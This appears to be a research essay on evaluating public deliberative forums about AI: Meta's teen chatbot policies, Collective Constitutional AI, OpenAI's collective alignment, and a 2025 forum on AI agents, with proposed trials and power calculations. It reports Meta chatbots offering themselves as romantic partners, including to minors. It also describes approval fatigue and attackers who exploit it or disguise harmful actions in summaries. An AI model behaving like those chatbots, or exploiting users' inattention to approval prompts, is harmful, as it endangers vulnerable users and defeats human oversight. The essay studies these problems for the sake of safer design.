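- In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, wrote for Meta that teenagers could use only a limited group of AI characters, focused on subjects such as education and sport and not on romance. They also promised parents a way to turn the characters off.
- In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. The new characters will also keep to subjects like education, sport and hobbies, according to Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*.
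- In July 2026 Meta began alerting parents when children talk to its AI about suicide or self-harm, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*, reported.
- In October 2026 it let parents see the topics of their children's conversations in the Meta AI app, though not the conversations themselves, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

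The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) orders Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. It also forbids adults to simulate such interactions with a minor. The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. It covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for introducing the measures, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Later that month, Meta reached a settlement worth up to $18 billion with 51 other attorneys general. New Mexico's attorney general told Fortune that the settlement lacked his state's direct ban on romantic chatbot interactions with minors, according to Gioino's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*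 (2026).

### Whether the forum caused any of this

Meta's rules for teenagers now include most of what the panels wanted. None of these changes restricts romance itself for adults.

The timing suggests that journalists and courts influenced the changes for teenagers more than the forum did. Meta removed the passages about children within weeks of Reuters' questions. It announced the pause in January 2026, ten days before the New Mexico trial began, though it said the reason was the new version of the characters. Mosseri and Wang attribute the company's approach to what it heard from parents. The forum may still have had some influence, for instance if staff who wanted tighter rules cited its results in meetings. No public evidence shows this, and without such evidence an assessor should not count the changes as uptake.

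A company could make uptake much easier to trace by giving an outside body a sealed list of its existing plans before the forum. Suppose a panel then backs 25 proposals, 16 of which were on the list, and the company carries out those 16 and 3 of the other 9. The company could truthfully announce that it followed 19 of 25 recommendations, or 76%, but the panel can have changed its plans on at most 3. Dated records of why the company adopted those 3 would help rule out other causes.

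A new rule also has to change what the product does. Meta's spokesman told Reuters that the company's policies already prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. The best check is to talk to the product, as a Reuters reporter did four months after Wongbandue's death. The reporter found that Meta's characters routinely proposed themselves as love interests.

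An assessor could do the same more systematically by writing, say, 300 openings that invite a chatbot to flirt, and running them before and after the rule changes. If the chatbot never flirts back after the change, the true rate at which it flirts back to openings like these is probably below 1%. (When an event doesn't occur in $n$ independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about $3/n$.) Real users will try things the testers didn't think of, so the company should also publish how often the rule fails in ordinary use.

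### Collective Constitutional AI

Two other projects connected public input to a model more directly. Each had about a thousand participants, but neither was a full deliberative panel because participants did not hear from experts or discuss the issues in groups.

The earlier one dates from 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write a constitution for a model. Constitutional AI trains a model to prefer answers that fit the constitution's principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe recruiting 1,002 adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

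Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own. Each had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. Moderators reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that a constitution could not meet, such as requiring the AI to report crimes.

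The researchers did not simply take the most popular ones. Software sorted participants into two groups with different patterns of votes, and the researchers scored each statement $s$ by its "group-aware consensus":

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g, s).$$

This multiplies the chances that a random member of each group $g$ agrees. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other support a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723, so this one would be left out despite having majority support overall. The researchers set the cut-off so that the new constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's.

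*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right about the smaller of the two opinion groups, because the scoring protects it, but it is right about smaller minorities. Suppose companion users are 4% of each opinion group and all of them reject a statement that 90% of everyone else accepts. Agreement in each group is 0.96 × 0.90 = 86.4%, and the score is 0.864² ≈ 0.75, so the statement enters the constitution even though every companion user rejects it.

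Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one. The public model showed less bias across nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did as well as the standard model on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question positively where the standard model refused to answer.

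These results show that the public's principles did not make the model less capable. Huang and colleagues said they had no direct measure of whether the model behaved as the public wanted. About eight months later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution. The lower bias probably helps users whom a model might otherwise stereotype. It is the closest the project came to measuring users' interests, but nobody measured how people fared after using either model.

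This research led to one traceable change in a product that people used. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, but the effect on disabled users is unknown.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI sets out the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which the company published early in 2025, describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour. OpenAI published a fuller account that August in *Collective alignment*.

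The participants, again about 1,000, lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer.

OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having one of its reasoning models rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If that figure is the share of answer pairs ranked in the same order, random ranking would score 50%, and people and the model disagreed on roughly one of the six pairs in each set of four answers. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.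 The comparison depends on how the model interpreted a document that leaves much open to interpretation, and the model's earlier training on human preferences may have made it agree with people more than the text alone would.

Researchers and a reasoning model then each drafted changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to the participants' rankings. OpenAI's staff adopted some changes, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. The staff also considered questions that participants had not faced, such as whether a more permissive rule could allow large-scale manipulation.

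OpenAI's account is better evidence of uptake than anything Meta has published about its 2023 forum, because it describes how participants' answers led to changes in the rules. But OpenAI says it did not check the final proposals with the participants, so it may have misread what they wanted. It could have checked fairly cheaply with a second survey that showed people the new wording and a few AI responses it would lead to.

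The rankings measured stated preferences, made quickly and about one conversation at a time. OpenAI gives the example that participants could judge erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. A person might sensibly prefer a warm, flirtatious answer in a single conversation and still be worse off after six months of such answers. The project did not measure these longer-term effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a feedback mechanism the company is investing in, so a later round could measure outcomes for users.

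### A randomised test

To learn whether a recommendation is good for users, the company has to try it on some of them and compare them with similar people who got something else. Comparing heavy and light users isn't enough, because the two groups may already differ. ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* describes a study of nearly a thousand people in which those who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, but loneliness may have led them to use it more. Random assignment removes this ambiguity because chance decides who gets which version.

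To test the friendship-only rule, for example, the researchers would build two versions of a companion that differ only in whether the chatbot will take part in romance. One follows the panel's recommendation and the other follows the company's default for adults. Before anyone uses them, some panel members should read sample conversations and confirm that the first version is what they meant.

**A blind choice** measures what users prefer. Each participant uses both versions for a week in random order and picks one to keep. Participants will notice that one of them declines to flirt, but nobody tells them which version the panel recommended or which the company favours. If the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a split of 55% to 45%, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, they need about

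$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.5^2}{0.05^2} = 784$$

users, each choosing once. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 784 people, a version would need at least 420 votes, or 53.6%, for its lead to be statistically significant.

**A wellbeing trial** measures what the rule does to people. The researchers assign other users at random to one version for six months, and compare the two groups on an outcome they have fixed in advance, such as a standard loneliness score. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations with the same power, they need

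$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

people in each group. An effect of 0.1 is small. It would move a typical user from the middle of the loneliness scale to about the 46th percentile. Small effects matter when a product has a great many users, and Mosseri and Wang describe Meta's updates as affecting billions. A company of that size could find 3,140 volunteers.

The trial might need more or fewer people than this. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users, only 37% answered the second time. At that rate, the trial would have to start with about 4,200 people in each group, and dropout could still bias the result if the people upset by the rule were the ones who left. Measuring loneliness at the start and adjusting for it would reduce the number needed at the end, to about 800 per group if people's first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7.

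A trial can miss a real benefit if it includes too few of the users the rule is meant to help. Suppose the rule lowers loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations among companion users and has no effect on anybody else. If companion users are 4% of the trial, the average effect is only 0.012, and detecting it would take about 109,000 people per group. A trial of companion users alone would need about 175 per group. An organisation that ran the mixed trial with 1,570 people per group would probably report that the rule made no difference, even though it helped companion users.

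Someone who has talked to the same romantic character every night for a year may grieve when it turns merely friendly, a loss that new users would not experience. The researchers should therefore analyse new and existing users separately, so that they don't confuse the effect of this loss with the effect of the rule. If existing users do badly but new ones do well, the company could apply the rule only to new accounts.

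Some people in the friendship-only group will go to another company for romance. The New Mexico court similarly reasoned that imposing strict age checks on Meta alone would drive users to other platforms. Researchers should compare everyone by the group they were first assigned to, including those who left. This shows what happens when one company adopts the rule, which is what the company needs to know. Asking participants about their use of other chatbots would show how much larger the effect might be if the whole industry adopted it.

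No researcher could ethically assign children to a romantic chatbot, so the trial for minors could compare friendly characters with no characters, perhaps when Meta releases its new ones. Adults would need protection too, including a way to leave at any time and a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse.

### Reading the results

The researchers should write down before the trial what each combination of results would mean. For a rule such as friendship only, the readings might be these:

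| Users choose | Wellbeing under the panel's rule | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's version | Better | Strong evidence that the recommendation benefits users |
| The panel's version | No meaningful difference | Users get what they like at no measured cost, so adopt it |
| The panel's version | Worse | The panel may share a mistake that users make, so warn users and don't make it the default |
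| The company's default | Better | Users dislike a rule that helps them |
| The company's default | No meaningful difference | The rule costs users something they like, so drop it unless bystanders gain enough |
| The company's default | Worse | The recommendation fails users on both standards |

If neither version is chosen more often, the decision should rest on the wellbeing result. "No meaningful difference" needs a definition, because a small trial can miss a real effect. With 1,570 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.07 standard deviations. A measured difference of 0.01 would rule out an effect of 0.1 or more in either direction, but a difference of 0.05 would not.

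The outcome in the third row is plausible, since people sometimes prefer answers that harm their relationships. The fifth may be the most likely outcome for adults. The British trial of warm and cold companions found no effect on average emotional health after a month, though it did not test romance specifically.

The fourth row is the most difficult. Suppose 60% of users choose the romantic version, but people assigned to the friendly one end up 0.1 standard deviations less lonely. The panel's recommendation then improves users' measured wellbeing but goes against their stated preference. Before deciding what to do, the company could show the trial's results to a fresh sample of users and let them choose. If 58% choose the friendly version, users' informed preference agrees with the panel, and the company has a good reason to make that version the default.

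If 60% still choose romance, they may care about something that a loneliness score does not measure, or they may think a small reduction in loneliness is not worth giving up a relationship they enjoy. Like the signs of dependency in the British trial, an effect this small seems enough to justify a friendly default that adults can switch off, but not a ban. A larger harm, or one concentrated in people who cannot easily protect themselves, as Wongbandue could not, would justify stronger restrictions.

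Even the best result would show only that the recommendation was good, and Meta's own safety staff might have proposed the same rule without a panel. To find out whether panels tend to give advice that benefits users, researchers would have to test many recommendations, chosen at random from the panel's output so that the company could not pick the promising ones. If half of them would help users by luck alone, 7 successes in 10 would be weak evidence, because luck would produce at least that many about 17% of the time. Luck would produce nine or more only about 1% of the time. Researchers could run the same trials on proposals that the company's staff wrote without seeing the panel's work, to learn whether the panel added anything to the staff's judgement.

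## A worked assessment of the 2025 forum on AI agents

In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 members of the public in the United States and India. Six companies backed this Industry-Wide Forum, including DoorDash and PayPal, which could soon have agents ordering people's dinners or paying their bills. It therefore matters to users whether the panel gave good advice.

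### What the organisers set out to do

When the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced the forum, it said the event would improve "product market fit" by giving companies foresight into what users want from agents. The lab also hoped to build trust and legitimacy with users, and to bring companies closer together to develop common standards. It promised to publish the findings and hold public webinars about them.

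The backers described the purpose more loosely. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*, DoorDash's director of community policy wanted "meaningful public input" and Microsoft wanted to understand public perspectives. The Collective Intelligence Project, which advised the forum, was interested in trade-offs, and its announcement, *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, points out that more oversight of an agent takes more effort from the user.

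In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) argue that agents should gain independence in four stages, much as cars moved from cruise control towards driving themselves. At first people make the decisions and the AI only advises. By the last stage the agent works alone, and people set policy and audit it. Human involvement should shrink only when measurements show that the agent has become more reliable. The paper, co-written by the lab's associate director, Alice Siu, lists the lab's public deliberations as one of three projects supporting this framework.

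Nobody at the forum promised that panel members would act for users in Pitkin's sense, or that users would be better off if companies followed the advice, so it would be unfair to mark the forum down for failing to prove either. But "what users want" is a claim about users that an assessor can test. The stricter checks become relevant if a company later cites the forum as evidence that its agent is good for its users.

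### What the panel concluded

Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab have both published summaries of the results:

- Members supported using agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks.
- They were cautious about complex medical and financial tasks, but more open to them with safeguards for privacy and user control, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalises an action.
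- They consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent.
- In both countries they preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones, and wanted agents to ask users about their norms instead of guessing from location or language.

These summaries give no percentages from before or after deliberation, so "favoured" could mean 55% or 95%. Readers also cannot tell from them whether members arrived with these opinions or formed them during the discussions. Meta links to the lab's full report, and the lab offers a fuller briefing on request.

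In its report on the AI glasses forum, held the same month, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab states that 47.2% of American members of the Industry-Wide Forum thought AI had positive impacts on their lives. But the report lists only the glasses forum as a source event for 2025, so the figure probably comes from that forum, and an assessor should leave it out.

The glasses forum offers a rough comparison because it had the same organiser and the same two countries. *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that its members also wanted products tailored to their culture. But Indians slightly preferred that governments set the rules for wearables in public places, while Americans preferred to leave it to individuals. A combined result for agents could hide a similar split. If the 503 members were divided about evenly between the countries,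 each national sample has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough to report the countries separately.

### The completed checks

The table applies all the checks to the two public summaries and the organisers' announcements.

| Check | What the published evidence shows | What is missing | Record that would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| User group defined | National samples of the general public answered a question about where "users" see value | Who counts as a user of an agent | A definition by task and frequency of use, written before recruitment |
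| Reading of interest stated | Mostly informed preference: what an informed public would like AI to do | Any standard for harm, such as money lost | A protocol that names the standard and how to measure it |
| Match on relevant traits | The organisers call both samples representative | Members' experience with agents and trust in AI | Both traits for members, the control group and people who declined |
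| Results by use | Findings for participants as a whole | Whether users and non-users agreed | Ratings before and after, by use at the start, for each country |
| Reasoning on users' behalf | General descriptions of the discussions | Whose interests members had in mind | Anonymised transcripts and a coded sample of reasons |
| Adoption | Companies welcomed the findings but named no product change | What changed, and what they had already planned | A sealed list of plans and a dated log of decisions |
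| Effect on users | Nothing | Whether the safeguards prevent losses, and at what cost in time | A randomised trial of the recommended safeguards |

The results by use and the effect on users matter most for the verdict because they relate directly to what users want and what helps them. Whether the panel can be credited with any benefit depends on adoption. If these records existed, the other gaps would be less worrying, since separate ratings for users can partly make up for a poor match.

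Members' reasoning matters most for the finding on disclosure. Someone who sends an agent to book a table already knows it is an agent, but the restaurant employee who answers the phone may not. Members who wanted disclosure may therefore have been imagining themselves as the person who answers. That would be a good reason for a disclosure rule, but the rule would then mainly serve people other than the agent's user.

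### How far users might differ from the panel

There is a good case for recruiting the general public for this forum. In the survey that the Collective Intelligence Project ran to inform the forum, most participants used AI tools daily, but almost none had let AI handle their money. Hardly anyone yet used the kind of agent the panel discussed, so the relevant group was mostly potential users, and a national sample is a sensible stand-in for them.

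The defence is limited because some members will never use an agent, and most of the others had to imagine how carefully they would read the fortieth approval request.

Even without separate ratings for users, an overall percentage would put limits on what users could think. If a share $u$ of members are users and a share $S$ of the whole panel supports a proposal, support among users is at least

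$$\frac{S-(1-u)}{u}.$$

Suppose that 30% of members had used an agent and that 80% of the panel supported final approval. If every non-user were in favour, support among users could be as low as 33%. Only a total above 85% would guarantee a majority among users. But for users to be evenly split when the total was 80%, about 93% of non-users would have to be in favour. That 43-point gap is possible, but it would be very wide for a proposal that seems to appeal to everyone.

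So if support for final approval was anywhere near 80%, most users probably shared it. Members' caution on medical and financial tasks less clearly reflects users' views. If 45% of the panel wanted agents to handle such tasks, a gap of only 10 points would put users at 52% and non-users at 42%, so most users would want this even though most of the panel did not. Without the missing percentages, an assessor also can't tell which findings avoid this problem.

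The lab could ask the 503 members about their AI use and then compare users with non-users, as Chang and colleagues did for the 2023 forum. This would not require holding another event.

### Whether companies changed anything

Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results showed the importance of the company's focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Her response was favorable, but results that confirm a company's priorities give it no reason to change them. Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president for AI policy, said the forum showed how companies and researchers can work together to make agents responsive to the people who use them, but he didn't mention any specific change to an agent.

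If a backer now adds an approval step, it will be hard to attribute the change to the panel, because some agents already have such steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Operator, an agent from OpenAI, which was not among the six backers. Operator asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences before it takes them, requires users to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Researchers were testing Operator with members of the public by September 2025, two months before the forum. Amazon Web Services' agents can also ask users to confirm an action, or hand control back so that users can change the action's details.

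A backer that already planned something similar would have lost nothing by endorsing the panel's advice. The evidence of uptake would be clearer if, say, the forum had led a backer to delay a launch until its agent could ask users about their cultural norms.

### Does final approval serve users?

Final approval is the panel's most concrete request, and research on people who supervise agents offers some evidence about it. The argument for it is that an agent can misunderstand an instruction, and its user may be the only person who knows that the hotel should be in Portland, Maine, not Portland, Oregon. A confirmation just before payment lets her catch the mistake before it costs her anything.

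An approval prompt works only if she reads the request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of such controls. As people get used to the prompts, they start approving without looking. The report also describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers who wear users down on purpose or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

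Users also switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them, or 36%. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically showing a command but not what it would do to the user's files. At least six reports involved both problems. Because these are reports of failures, they leave out mistakes that users caught and never mentioned, so they can't show how often approval works.

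Software developers, who have used agents heavily, report a similar experience. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervising agents demanding even when their workload had fallen. Those who watched the agent's output and interrupted it when necessary reviewed approval requests less closely. That may be sensible, since they were already supervising in another way, but it means the approval button protected them less than it appeared to.

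*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A company that sees users approve 99% of requests could conclude that the agent is nearly always right, when many users have just stopped reading. This is a problem for the staged approach that Cheng, Cheng and Siu propose, because if a company measures reliability partly by approval rates, inattentive users will make the agent look ready for more freedom before it is.

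#### Counting the cost of asking

Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of requests matters so much. Let $e$ be the chance that an action is wrong, $L$ the loss if it goes ahead, $c$ the chance that the user catches the mistake, and $k$ the cost of reading the request. Asking is worthwhile when

$$e\,c\,L > k.$$

A hypothetical user's agent does 50 things for her each week, two of them payments. One action in a hundred is wrong. A wrong payment costs her $60 on average, and any other mistake costs $2. Reading a request takes 20 seconds, which she values at 10 cents.

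If the agent asks only about the payments, she is attentive and catches half the mistakes. Approval saves her an average of 60 cents a week and takes 20 cents' worth of her time. If it asks about all 50 actions, her attention slips and she catches only one mistake in ten. Approval then saves her about 22 cents a week and takes $5 worth of her time. Even her payments are less safe, because the saving on them falls from 60 cents to 12. She could recover most of the time by clicking without reading, but then she would have almost no protection.

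The fall in attention from one half to one tenth is a guess, and averages understate losses that a person could never recover from, such as an emptied savings account. Both are reasons for an agent to keep asking the user about large or irreversible actions, even when mistakes are very rare. When the user can easily undo a mistake, $L$ is small and a prompt is usually not worth it.

#### What the panel probably meant

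Panel members wanted approval as a condition for letting agents take on high-risk tasks, but they were already content to let agents handle low-risk ones. Similarly, *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some entirely.

Other surveys suggest that people accept the burden when the stakes are high enough. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, a large majority wanted agents to ask first in high-stakes settings and accepted that this would make the agents slower. By contrast, fewer than half of the American members at the glasses forum wanted glasses that interrupt the wearer for permission before capturing something. When the lab asked about a future in which most people wear such glasses, support fell during deliberation from 46.9% to 40.5%, though the fall in the average rating could be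 due to chance. The difference may be due to frequency, since glasses might interrupt their wearer dozens of times a day, while an agent that pays the rent needs to ask once a month.

The evidence on fatigue also comes mostly from software work, where an agent may issue hundreds of commands in an afternoon. Someone who uses an agent to renew her car insurance is in a very different position, and there has been much less research on people like her. One exception, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), gave 31 people representative tasks to attempt with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, and found that the participants were generally impressed. A study of that size can uncover problems with the agents' design, but it is too small to estimate how often users would catch a rare mistake.

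Medical tasks, and to some extent financial ones, pose a harder problem. A user can tell whether the agent has chosen the right pharmacy, but probably not whether two drugs are dangerous together. When asked for approval, she is much better at catching mistakes about what she wanted than mistakes about what is good for her. The panel was most cautious about the tasks on which an ordinary person's approval may be least useful. For some of them, a pharmacist's approval would protect her better.

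Approval could even leave users worse off if it shifts the blame to them. Consumer Reports' *The Future of Consumer-Authorized AI Agents* lists liability among the unsolved problems, along with giving people robust permissions without "permission fatigue". A company might argue that a customer who pressed "confirm" accepted the mistake. People seem to want more protection than that. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, most participants held the builders of AI primarily accountable. Among people who use AI daily for work, three-quarters thought automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes were very important, and 94% wanted a person to step in when AI makes an error.

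Final approval therefore probably serves users if the agent asks rarely, about actions that are costly or hard to undo, and shows in plain words what will happen. The company should also remain responsible for mistakes that a reasonable user would miss. Nothing in the summaries suggests that the panel opposed any of these conditions, but a company could ignore all of them and still truthfully claim to require final approval.

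#### How a company could find out

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers a useful experimental design. It compares three arrangements: the user approves every action, a model handles some actions and refers the rest to the user, or the agent follows four standing rules the user wrote in advance. The researchers classified each action as either required by the assigned task or beyond it, which makes it possible to count both mistakes, allowing an action the user didn't ask for and blocking one she needed.

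To measure attention, the company could plant known errors in the agent's output and check whether users catch them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. For example, the agent could occasionally propose paying the wrong person, while the company makes sure that no money can move. If 60% of users catch the error when the agent asks only about payments, and 40% do when it asks about everything, about 95 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

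Users would have to agree to the planted errors beforehand, and people who expect errors will read more carefully than usual. Spreading a few errors over several months would reduce the problem. The company should also record the time users spend on requests, the real losses they suffer and how many turn approval off. Any of the forum's six backers that offers an agent to the public could run such a trial.

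### The verdict

There is moderate evidence that the forum captured informed opinion among adults in the two countries. The lab used an established method and had outsiders check the briefing materials, but the summaries don't report how far opinion moved or how the panel compared with a control group.

The forum is fairly weak evidence of what users of agents want, though it is somewhat stronger on final approval. A separate survey also found a large majority in favour of final approval, but it came from an organisation that had also advised the forum. The panel may well have been more cautious about medical and financial tasks than users would be.

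There is no direct evidence yet that the forum made users better off. Research on supervision gives reasonable support for asking users for final approval of a few consequential actions, and counts against asking them to approve everything. The panel seems to have given users one piece of advice that is probably good, but that companies could easily carry out badly.

Ratings broken down by how much participants use agents would change this verdict most quickly. If clear majorities of experienced users in both countries supported final approval after hearing about fatigue, there would be moderate or strong evidence that users want it. The lab should also publish the arguments members read for and against final approval, because support from people who heard only about the protection would count for less. A trial in which limited approval caught planted errors and reduced real losses would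 be good evidence of benefit, and a dated decision traceable to the forum would justify giving the panel part of the credit.

The grade would be lower if experienced users rejected final approval even for payments, or missed planted errors nearly as often with it as without it. If a company cited the panel's advice when refusing to refund someone who had clicked "confirm", that would also count against the forum's usefulness to users, though not against its members.
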